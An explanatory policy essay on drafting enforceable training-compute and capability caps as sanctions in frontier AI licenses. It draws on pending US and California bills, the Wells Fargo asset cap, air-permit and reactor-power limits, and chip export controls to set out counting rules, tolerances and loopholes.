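# Writing enforceable compute and capability caps into frontier AI license conditions

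## What a scaling cap is and who could impose one

A scaling cap is a legal limit on how large or how capable an artificial intelligence developer's systems may become. It suits cases where a company licensed by the government to build the most advanced ("frontier") AI models breaks a condition of its license, and the regulator wants to keep it from building something more dangerous while it fixes the problem. Revoking the license would achieve that, but it would also take away products that customers rely on and cut off the income that pays for the fix, including the salaries of safety staff. A fine would leave the company free to grow. Under a cap, the licensee (the developer that holds the license) keeps its existing models and its business, but may not exceed a stated size or capability until the regulator lifts the limit.

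As far as the public record shows, no government has used a scaling cap to sanction an AI developer. Anyone drafting one has to work from bills, technical measurement and the numerical limits that regulators set for other industries.

### The quantities involved

Developers train a model by running vast amounts of text, images and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs improve. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both consist of arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, in operations per second.) More training compute has generally meant a more capable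 model, which is why increasing it is called "scaling" and why lawmakers often treat compute as a rough stand-in for danger.

Training runs on specialized chips such as Nvidia's H100, which developers link into clusters that can work on a single training run. Suppose a licensee has 100,000 H100-class chips and a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP, a five followed by 26 zeros. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 training operations a second. If a large run achieves 40% of that peak, the whole fleet performs about 4×10^19 a second and would reach the cap in roughly 145 days. In a full year it could perform two and a half times the capped amount, so the cap's effect depends heavily on whether it applies to each model separately or to everything the licensee trains in a year. If the condition left this open, the licensee could choose the interpretation it preferred.

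A model's ability can also increase without a matching increase in compute. Testers measure ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. A developer can raise a model's scores through distillation, which means training it on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The model then gains some of the other model's ability with much less compute than the other model needed.

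### Trigger thresholds and caps

A scaling cap is a number that a licensee may not exceed. Most of the numbers in AI law are instead trigger thresholds, which a developer may lawfully cross but must then do something for the government, such as file a report, run a test or publish a safety plan. The European Union's AI Act attaches extra duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, uses 10^26. A bill now before the California legislature, AB 1, would lower the state's figure to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *RTFB*, a column of close readings of bills.

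The difference between a reporting trigger and a cap matters when two parties count the same training run differently. Suppose the licensee's engineers log a run at 4.8×10^26 FLOP, while the regulator's examiners, who also count some failed restarts, arrive at 5.2×10^26. With a trigger of 10^26, the disagreement doesn't matter because both figures are far above the line. Even a developer right at the trigger can easily protect itself by filing a report it may not owe. With a cap of 5×10^26, the licensee is in compliance by its engineers' count but in violation, and subject to penalties, by the examiners' count. Its only precaution is to stop well short of the cap, and if it stops at 4.5×10^26, it gives up a tenth of the compute its license allows. The licensee therefore has a financial interest in every counting rule and a reason to litigate the vague ones.

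A threshold that only triggers reporting can be imprecise. Legislators can set it low enough to catch a few harmless models and let the regulator identify those from the reports. A definition of training compute that works well enough for this purpose may fail when a penalty depends on it.

A developer can report crossing a threshold after the fact, but a cap has to stop the training run before it crosses, so the regulator also needs figures during training. If the regulator learns of the excess only later, the model already exists, and the licensee will resist the remaining remedies (deleting the weights or locking them away) far harder than a request to halt.

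### Four places to set the limit

A regulator could attach the limit to four different things. The sample conditions below are inventions for the imaginary licensee.

| What the cap limits | A sample condition | What an inspector checks |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No model trained with more than 5×10^26 FLOP | Operations performed |
| Chips and clusters | No more than 100,000 H100-class chips, and no more than 25,000 in one cluster | Hardware and the links between machines |
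| Capability | No model that scores above a set level on a named benchmark | Test results |
| Deployment and internal use | No release of a new model, and no use of it in the licensee's own AI research, without approval | Who uses the model, and for what |

A cap can limit chips, the operations they perform, the abilities of the model those operations produce, or the uses people make of those abilities. Limits nearer the start of this sequence are easier to check. Chips are physical objects in buildings that draw a measurable amount of power. But a chip count is weak evidence of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same hardware. Capability is much closer to what worries the regulator, yet it can be tested only once a model exists, and a licensee that will be penalized for a high score has a motive to produce a low one. A limit on use leaves the dangerous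 model on the licensee's servers, where a thief could copy it. A regulator can combine these limits, though the license will then have more clauses to dispute.

Any of these limits can be a fixed level, such as the 5×10^26 figure, or a limit on speed. A license could limit speed by letting the licensee at most double its largest run each year, or by requiring a wait between finishing one model and using it to build the next. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A fixed level seems the more natural choice for a company that has broken its license, because a speed limit would let it keep growing before it has repaired anything. Much of the current legislative drafting, however, concerns speed and applies to the whole industry.

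### The legal position in December 2026

No federal statute in the United States licenses frontier developers, so there is not yet a federal license to attach a cap to. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation and began opposing the states' attempts at it. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill. An earlier *RTFB* by Mowshowitz lists its provisions, which include hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers for the administration. These are most of the tools a regulator would need to enforce a cap. One objection to the bill was that it wrote figures such as 10^26 into its definitions, where only Congress could update them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that favors independent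 verifiers, made a broader version of this argument in a 2026 press release on Capitol Releases, saying that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." A license condition partly answers this objection because the regulator can revise a number in a license without going back to Congress, though this also gives the licensee a reason to lobby for changes.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current federal proposals. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in what a regulator could use to cap a single firm.

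**The SAFE AI Act** comes closest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released it as a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, make companies adhere to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to frontier development. Training compute and chips are both inputs, so the clause covers three of the four kinds of cap. The draft would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of internal use, and Hashim and colleagues interpret the two powers together as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would be placed inside AI companies, which would give the regulator a way to check compliance.

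The clause would be an awkward basis for a sanction. In the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, companies must "specify" the bounds as well as adhere to them, so a licensee could argue that the company chooses the number. The power, as they describe it, also applies to frontier developers generally and does not depend on a violation. That would help CAISI, because it would not have to prove a breach first. But a company that alone received a tight bound soon after breaking a rule would call it a punishment that Congress had never authorized, and a court would have to decide how far the agency's authority extended. The regulator would have a stronger case if every developer already had a bound, because the violator's cap would then be a lower figure on a scale that the whole industry reported against.

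The draft would also delay most of its measures, presumably including the power over growth and inputs, for 18 months. The Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost at once. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes these orders as a targeted authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and lists civil penalties as the response to violations. A developer that had hidden an incident or skipped a required test might deserve a cap even if its models posed no such danger.

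**The MONITOR Act**, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues call a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private bodies called independent verification organizations would do the testing. If the regulator may attach conditions to its approval, it could include a cap among them. If it may only approve or refuse, it could impose a partial cap by refusing any model from the violator above a stated size. Either way, its leverage would come at release, after training had finished, so it would have little influence over a company content to keep a strong model for its own researchers. SAFE contains the express power to limit growth and MONITOR contains the license, so a drafter who wanted a scaling cap as a license condition would need to combine them.

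**The FRONTIER Act**, in Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three. It gives a regulator power to intervene in a crisis. The version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026 would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would have required a new finding. Such an order could freeze a training run. It would be hard to use to keep a licensee at one scale for the year or two that rebuilding its safety procedures might take, because the Secretary would have to show repeatedly that catastrophe was imminent.

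The executive branch is already acting on its own. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR's approval requirement as in effect formalizing what the Trump administration already does, and they report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Such pressure may well slow a company down, but it does not create a written condition with a numerical limit and a penalty for exceeding it.

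States might also impose a cap. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that FRONTIER grew out of, included a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but none of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws. On December 7, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

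The most relevant of the California bills for anyone drafting a cap is Senator Josh Becker's SB 27. Mowshowitz reports that it would limit the share of a frontier developer's compute that goes to AI research, delay the use of new models in that research, and potentially set speed limits and even absolute limits on capability, with the government adjusting the limits over time. The proportional limit is weak as a sanction because it restricts how a company uses its chips but not how many it acquires. If the permitted share were 30%, the imaginary licensee could devote 30,000 of its 100,000 chips to AI research, and buying another 100,000 would raise the allowance to 60,000. To stop a violator from scaling further, the regulator would need the absolute limits.

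None of these proposals is law, and federal AI bills have made little progress. Eleven cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that goes further than any cap. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills it has not passed by then. Even if Congress passed SAFE in the first half of 2027, the power to limit growth would probably not start until the second half of 2028. A California bill signed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect on January 1, 2028, so it is quite possible that a state regulator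 will be the first able to cap a frontier developer.

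## How other regulators write numerical limits that hold

The closest precedent for a scaling cap is the Federal Reserve's 2018 order barring Wells Fargo from growing until the bank had repaired its management. Other agencies have long limited what factories emit, the power at which reactors run and which chips companies may export. Few of those limits are sanctions, but they are useful to a drafter because companies and their lawyers have had time to look for gaps in them.

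### A bank that could not grow

Wells Fargo employees had opened millions of checking accounts and credit cards without customers' knowledge, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5*. On February 2, 2018, the Fed responded with a consent order, which the bank's board signed. The order limited the bank's growth, a penalty that Reuters (2026) describes as the central bank's first of its kind.

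The limit takes up one paragraph of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), and both numbers in it come from the FR Y-9C, a financial form that the bank already filed every quarter. The ceiling is the bank's total consolidated assets at the end of 2017, on line 12 of Schedule HC, which came to about $1.95 trillion. The figure to compare with it comes from line 5 of Schedule HC-K, which gives average assets over a quarter. At the end of each quarter, starting on June 30, 2018, the test was:

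(average assets this quarter + average assets last quarter) ÷ 2 ≤ total assets on December 31, 2017

Because the test used averages, the bank could not pass it by selling assets on the last day of a quarter and buying them back the next morning. The averages also allowed the bank to hold $2.00 trillion in one quarter if it had held $1.90 trillion in the quarter before. The word "consolidated" set the counting boundary (the rule for which companies and activities go into the total), so moving loans into a subsidiary would not have lowered the bank's total.

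Wells Fargo could not "take any action that would cause" the average to exceed the ceiling. This wording is looser than the rest, because a bank does not fully control its size. Depositors can send it money without being asked, and Wells Fargo could have argued that such growth was not its action. An AI developer decides when to start and stop its training runs, so a drafter can write that the licensee "shall not exceed" the cap.

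The order names no specific penalty for exceeding the limit. It didn't need one, because federal banking law already penalizes a bank that violates a final order. A new AI statute may not be backed by a similar law, in which case the license condition would have to state the penalty itself.

To have the cap lifted, the bank had to submit plans for better board oversight and risk management within 60 days, win the Fed's approval of them, carry them out, and pass a review by outside experts whom the Fed accepted. The cap would end only when the Fed confirmed in writing that the bank had done all this. The order required the review to be finished by September 30, 2018, but the cap lasted until June 3, 2025, when the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that the bank had met the conditions. The rest of the order ended in March 2026, after a second outside review, according to the Federal Reserve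 (2026).

The ceiling was exact, but lifting it depended on the Fed's judgment of whether the repairs were satisfactory. That gave the Fed a great deal of leverage, and it meant that a restriction with a first deadline eight months away ran for more than seven years. A court might have objected to that, but the bank gave up its right to a hearing and to judicial review when it signed the order, so no judge ever reviewed the wording. An AI licensee that had not consented to its cap would be much freer to sue.

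In April 2020, with small businesses short of cash in the pandemic, the Fed made one exception and let the bank leave certain loans from two government emergency programs out of the total. The Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) requires the bank to give its processing fees from the first, the Paycheck Protection Program, to the Treasury or an approved nonprofit within 45 days of the end of the quarter. For the second, the Main Street program, the bank had to agree with the Fed on how much of the benefit to hand over before it could exclude any loans. An AI regulator might want a similar exception, say for a run that serves public health, and taking away the profit would discourage the licensee from relabeling its ordinary work to qualify.

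The cap appears to have restrained Wells Fargo. *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo* reports that its assets were $1.895 trillion at the end of 2018, 3% lower than a year before, so the bank was keeping a margin below the ceiling. By early 2020 it had also shed spare cash and expanded its reverse repo business (short-term lending against securities), according to *How the Fed's asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. A dollar of cash and a dollar of lending count the same toward total assets, so the bank used its limited room for whatever earned more. A developer under a compute cap would presumably use its limited FLOP the same way.

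The cost of the cap became clearer when interest rates fell in 2020. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* reports that net interest income, the bank's largest source of revenue, dropped 18% in the second quarter, and that its chief financial officer estimated the drop might have been half as large if the bank had been free to grow. The article also reports that the bank had lost more than $200 billion in market value since 2018, though much of that loss came in 2020, when the pandemic was also pushing bank shares down. By March 2026, nine months after the cap ended, Wells Fargo (2026) was reporting assets of about $2.1 trillion.

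### Air permits and the problem of annual totals

The Fed could rely on a form that accountants had been refining for decades. A factory's emissions are harder to add up, and American air-pollution regulators have had to work out which limits an inspector can check.

A new plant faces a much stricter review if it is a "major" source of pollution. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Limiting Potential to Emit in New Source Permitting* (1989) explains that this depends on how much the plant has the potential to emit. The EPA starts from what the plant would release if it ran at full capacity all year, then subtracts only the reductions that an enforceable limit guarantees. A company that wants to avoid the stricter review therefore has a reason to ask for a permit limit, and to prefer one that will never restrict its operations.

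In *United States v. Louisiana-Pacific*, decided in the late 1980s, a federal court in Colorado considered a wood-panel maker whose permits capped its total emissions. The court refused to count those blanket caps when calculating the plants' potential to emit, though it would have counted limits on operating hours or the amount of material processed. An inspector can check hours and tonnages against ordinary business records, but nobody can say how much a plant released over a year without continuous measurement.

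Suppose a boiler emits 50 pounds of a pollutant an hour and the threshold for a major source is 100 tons a year. Running nonstop for 8,760 hours, the boiler would emit 219 tons. A permit could say "no more than 97.5 tons a year" or "no more than 3,900 hours a year, recorded in a daily log". These limits are equivalent at 50 pounds an hour, but the limit on hours is easier to check, because an inspector who visits in August can compare the log with the fuel bills instead of reconstructing eight months of emissions.

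EPA guidance asks permit writers to pair any emission total with a limit on operation or production. EPA calls a limit that passes its test "enforceable as a practical matter". The permit must set a technically accurate limit, identify the equipment it covers, set a time period, and say how the company will show compliance, including what it will monitor and record. A limit on emissions alone can pass if the plant has continuous emission monitors. Courts have since questioned EPA's requirement that the federal government be able to enforce every such limit, but the practical test has survived, and EPA still lists the 1989 document among its guidance.

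The guidance also covers the period over which a limit applies. Under a calendar-year limit, an agency may have to wait until December to prove a violation. EPA prefers limits that cover a month or less, or else a rolling total, in which the company adds up its previous twelve months at the end of each month. A rolling total allows for busy seasons and still lets the agency check for a breach every month. The guidance also addresses sham limits, which a company accepts to get a permit quickly but never intends to keep.

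For the imaginary AI licensee, a cap of 5×10^26 FLOP is like the annual tonnage, and chip-hours are like the boiler's hours. At 40% of peak speed, an H100 fleet needs about 347 million chip-hours to reach the cap, and an inspector could check those hours against job schedules and power bills. But if the licensee's engineers raised efficiency to 50%, the same hours would yield 6.25×10^26 FLOP, which is over the cap. If the regulator assumed the worst case, as EPA usually does, it would count every chip at full peak speed and allow only 139 million chip-hours. The licensee would object, with some justification, that no real training run comes close to peak. Counting operations continuously, as monitors do with a smokestack's emissions, would make the assumption unnecessary if the regulator could trust the counter.

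### Reactor power, averages and measurement error

A nuclear reactor's license states the maximum heat the reactor may produce, in megawatts. Operators calculate this heat from the pressure, temperature and flow of water and steam, because no instrument measures it directly. The result depends most on feedwater, the water pumped in to become steam. Automatic valves constantly adjust its flow, so even a steady reactor shows brief peaks and dips.

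For 27 years the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handled peaks in reactor power through an internal document known as the Jordan memo. It let a plant exceed its limit by up to 2% for 15 minutes, or by less for longer, as long as average power over an eight-hour shift stayed within the limit. In August 2007 the NRC replaced the memo with a reminder that licensees may not intentionally exceed their limits at all. The NRC's slides from a meeting that November, *Licensed Power Limit* (2007), state that the change "has led to uncertainty about what constitutes compliance" and describe the matter as "not a safety issue". The limits had not changed, and the uncertainty came entirely from the lack of a tolerance rule setting how much excess is lawful and for how long.

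An industry group, the Nuclear Energy Institute, drafted a replacement, and NRC staff accepted it in *Safety Evaluation Regarding Endorsement of NEI Guidance* (Kobetz, 2008). Under the replacement, operators may not intentionally raise power above the limit, even for a moment. Small, short fluctuations outside their direct control are not violations, provided the average stays at or below the limit. Operators monitor the average over two hours and over each shift. If they find the reactor above its limit, they must promptly reduce power and then assess whether the event requires a report to the NRC. Before a planned step that could push power over the limit, such as switching feedwater pumps, they should lower power.

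The old memo allowed a plant a fixed amount of excess, which it could use on purpose. Under the new guidance, the regulator considers why the excess happened, which is harder to exploit but requires records of what the operators did and intended. An AI license condition could also treat planned and accidental excess differently. A licensee that plans a run of 5.1×10^26 FLOP would breach its cap as soon as the run began. One that plans a run of 4.8×10^26 FLOP and finishes slightly over the cap because hardware failures destroyed some work has a better excuse, though the rule about pumps suggests that it should have set aside compute for restarts.

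Averaging is harder to apply to limits on AI compute. A reactor's power and a bank's assets can fall, so a low period can offset a high one, but the number of operations used to train a model only increases. An average could suit a limit on the number of chips in use or the rate at which the licensee uses them. It is meaningless for the total number of operations used to train a single model, so the only tolerance that limit can include is an allowance for counting error.

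In reactor licensing, safety analyses have traditionally assumed that a reactor might be running about 2% above its license limit because of measurement error. A plant that installs a more precise flowmeter needs less of that margin, and NRC's *Power Uprate Process* (2019) allows it to apply for a limit up to 2% higher. NRC's *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station, Units 2 and 3* records one such increase, from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts.

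The gain depends on the flowmeter's accuracy. In January 2004 the NRC raised the limit for the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska from 1,500 to 1,524 megawatts. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the supplier then warned that the flowmeter might be inaccurate, and the limit was back at 1,500 by May, before the plant had used the increase. The NRC later withdrew its approval of one type of ultrasonic flowmeter for justifying such increases.

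A regulator could treat an AI developer's logs in the same way. If it wants no model above 5×10^26 FLOP and the licensee's count could be 10% too low, the license should set the cap at about 4.5×10^26. If the licensee used an approved logging system accurate to 2%, the cap could be 4.9×10^26. This would give the licensee a reason to measure accurately, and the cap would return to the lower number if the system proved unreliable.

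### Chips designed to fit under an export limit

The reactor rules are designed for an operator who tries to stay within the limit but sometimes exceeds it by accident. Export controls on AI chips illustrate a different problem, in which a company designs a product to get around the limit.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a license to send advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption that it would refuse. Exporters could still apply, so this was technically a trigger threshold, but the presumption made it work much like a cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives the purpose as limiting China's access to advanced computing for military and surveillance uses. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the rate of data exchange with other chips. The limit on data exchange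 was 600 gigabytes a second.

Nvidia could avoid the export controls by keeping a chip below just one of the two limits. Within about a month, Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022) reported that Chinese sellers were advertising the A800, a version of the company's A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Its other main specifications were the same or nearly so, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* quotes Nvidia's statement that the chip met "the U.S. Government’s clear test", which it did. Fortune (2023) notes that the H800, a similar version of the newer H100, also stayed below the data-rate limit. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips train one model together, but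 the A800 kept all or nearly all of the A100's computing speed.

A year later, the government rewrote the rule to drop the data-rate test and rely mainly on a chip's total processing performance. This score is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a license. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly that (300 × 16 = 4,800). The A100's published peak is 312 trillion, so it scores 4,992, and the A800 scores the same if it calculates at the same speed.

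The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also adds a test of performance density, which is a chip's score divided by its area in square millimeters. The stated aim is to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". If a designer split a chip with a score of 4,992 and a density of 6 into three equal chips, each would score only 1,664 but still have a density of 6. The rule would cover all three, because it applies to any chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Officials said this test would catch the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily, although on the figures above the rule would cover the A800 for its total performance alone.

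The bureau also had to clarify its unit of measurement. The 2022 rule measured speed in "operations" without defining the term. An exporter pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition, and the bureau agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The 2023 text counts one multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed. It ignores the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for sparse data, where the chip can skip many of the zeros. A FLOP cap needs equally detailed definitions.

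The bureau made a mistake in explaining its corrected rule. It told one commenter that it "retains" the data-rate parameter, but the new thresholds do not include that parameter, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as removed. The operative text is clear enough to settle the matter. In a dispute over a license with vaguer wording, a similar mistake in the regulator's explanation could become the licensee's strongest evidence.

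Nvidia also designed its next chip for China, the H20, around the new numbers. It scored just under 2,400, where one of the rule's lower tiers begins. With an exact limit, honest companies know what they may do, but any company can design a product to fall just below it. The chip rules partly address this by letting regulators notify a particular company that a particular export needs a license because of the risk of misuse, without waiting for a new rule. The equivalent in an AI license would be an anti-circumvention clause, which forbids arrangements whose purpose or effect is to defeat the cap, and a power to halt a specific run. Both are vaguer than a number, so they are easier to challenge in court.

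### A checklist for a cap

A cap that lacks any of the following parts gives the licensee something to exploit or to litigate.

| Part | What the condition has to settle | How other regulators have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | What may not exceed the number | A bank's total assets; a reactor's heat output |
| Unit | What counts as one | A multiplication and an addition count as two operations |
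| Counting boundary | Which companies, equipment and activities count | The bank's subsidiaries count; certain emergency loans do not |
| Period | When counting starts, and how often someone checks | An average of two quarters; a twelve-month total updated monthly |
| Measuring method | Which form, meter or formula decides | A named line on a financial form; a calculation from feedwater flow |
| Tolerance | How much excess is lawful, and who bears measurement error | Brief fluctuations that operators do not cause; a lower limit for plants with less precise meters |
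| Records | What the licensee keeps and files, and by when | A log of operating hours; progress reports within 30 days of each quarter's end |
| Consequence of breach | What the licensee must do, and what it pays | Prompt reduction of power and an assessment for reporting |
| Route to release | Who lifts the cap, and on what evidence | Approved plans, an outside review and written notice |

An AI cap needs all nine, but a compute cap also loosens as training methods improve, and within months the capped figure can stop matching the risk it was meant to limit. The older limits mostly don't have this problem. A megawatt of reactor heat is as dangerous this year as last year. The ceiling on Wells Fargo even grew tighter, because it stayed at about $1.95 trillion for seven years while consumer prices rose by more than a quarter. The chip rules come closest to having the same problem, and the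 government took a year to rewrite them.

The condition therefore has to specify when the regulator will reconsider the cap and what evidence could justify lowering it. Otherwise, a licensee whose cap drops from 5×10^26 to 3×10^26 FLOP can call the change a second punishment for the same offense. If the license schedules a review every six months from the start, the lower figure is part of the original sanction.

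## Capping training compute: what gets counted

A license condition worded "no model trained with more than 5×10^26 FLOP" doesn't specify how to calculate the total or which activities count toward it. Developers already have standard methods of calculation. Deciding which activities to count is harder, and the same model can be 4% under the cap or 26% over it depending on which are included.

### Two ways to calculate the total

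In its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) describes two methods and lets developers choose. One starts from the model's design. For a typical large language model, training compute is approximately:

6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the weights that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model reads. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how each weight should change takes about four more. In many large models, only some of the parameters process any given token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, recommends counting only those "active" parameters.

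The imaginary licensee pretrains a model with 10^12 active parameters on 8×10^13 tokens. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 8×10^13 = 4.8×10^26 FLOP, so the run complies.

The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same input. This work is negligible for short inputs but grows with their length. In a standard design that represents each token with 16,000 numbers, training on inputs of 100,000 tokens would take about 50% more compute than the formula predicts. A licensee close enough to its cap for this difference to matter should have to count the operations in each pass through the network and multiply by the number of passes, a method the Commission also describes.

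The other method starts from the hardware:

chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, the licensee's 100,000 chips perform about 3.5×10^24 FLOP a day. At that rate, they would reach the cap in 145 days and finish the pretraining run in 139.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the utilization figure. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Over 145 days, this fleet would perform 2.5×10^26 operations at the low end and 7.5×10^26 at the high end, so an inspector who knew only the chips and the dates couldn't tell whether the licensee had complied.

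The two methods often disagree. In a comparison of 23 estimates, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If the licensee's figures were 4.2×10^26 and 5.9×10^26, the mean would be 4.98×10^26, just inside the cap. But the licensee could lower the mean by understating either figure. It would be safer to make one method binding and use the other to catch errors.

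The tolerances in the current guidance are also too loose for a cap. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so if a developer reports 4.8×10^26, the actual figure could be anywhere from 3.4×10^26 to 6.2×10^26. To be sure that no model exceeded 5×10^26, a regulator that accepted this margin would have to limit the reported figure to about 3.8×10^26. Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from detailed tracking of minor activities that together use less than 20% of the total. They reason that such omissions hardly matter because compute thresholds work in factors of ten. Under a cap of 5×10^26, however, a licensee could pretrain at 4.8×10^26, spend another 1.1×10^26 on "minor" activities, and still report a compliant model.

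### What the existing rules include

After pretraining, the licensee uses 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. It has also used 0.5×10^26 FLOP to have an older model write some of the training text (synthetic data). The total is 6.3×10^26 FLOP, which breaches the cap only if those two activities count toward it.

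If the license didn't define training compute, the licensee could reasonably argue that compute used outside the final pretraining run doesn't count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute and that estimates typically cover only that final run.

The EU's AI Act avoids that argument by using "cumulative" compute. The European Commission tells developers to count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", with listed exceptions. Compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating private synthetic data counts, so the licensee's total would be 6.3×10^26.

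The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, measures training compute in "integer or floating-point operations" and counts the original training run plus "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. (Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialized set of data.) The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended New York's RAISE Act to use the same wording. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

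Reinforcement learning clearly counts in both states. It is less clear whether generating synthetic data does. A regulator could argue that the total "shall include" the listed items, which suggests that the list is not exhaustive. The licensee would reply that every listed item changes a model's weights, while generating text does not.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much broader count. Its main principle is that a developer should count everything it spends on a project, whether or not the final model strictly needed it. The paper would allow exemptions for resources that others have released openly and for work that only reduces risks to society. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to file an itemized report justifying each estimate and exemption. The paper also recommends independent thresholds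 for cost and compute, and regular updates to the rules, for example every three or six months.

The guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, left discarded training branches and some repeated calculations out of the compute count. Casper and colleagues, writing partly in response, argue that such exclusions give developers a reason to move work into whatever the rules exempt. Their argument was about trigger thresholds, but it is stronger for a cap, because a licensee that games the count gets a larger model than its license allows.

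### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that pretraining used roughly 99% of a model's training compute when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share used by stages after pretraining at 10% to 20%, and many expected it to rise. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore leave a growing share of training compute uncapped.

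Even if a clause mentions reinforcement learning, it can miss most of the compute that reinforcement learning uses. The model must generate attempts before it can learn from them, and generating them is inference. An extreme example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the compute used to update the weights would have included about one operation in 540.

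Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. This includes AlphaGo Zero's games, because each one depended on how well the program played at that moment. A license could use plainer words and count "all operations used to generate, score and learn from the model's attempts".

The word "score" matters because developers often train a separate reward model to judge the attempts. The European Commission does not require developers to count the compute used to train that reward model. If the license copied this exception, the licensee could use 10^26 FLOP to train an excellent reward model and pass some of the benefit to the capped model without counting that compute toward the total.

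Under the Commission's rule, a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But the rule exempts publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. The imaginary licensee could therefore publish its synthetic text and subtract 0.5×10^26 from its total. For openly released resources in general, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released shortly before the project began, for instance within six months. A capped licensee should probably have to count its own releases however old they are.

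Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the count. They argue that a developer can use the same text to train many models, and that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset a machine wrote. The second point is less of a problem for a licensee under close supervision, because an examiner can search its computing logs for the jobs that generated the data. Reuse across models does need a rule, because a licensee that could divide the 0.5×10^26 among five models would add only 0.1×10^26 to each model's total. The license could prevent this by counting the full amount toward every model that uses the data.

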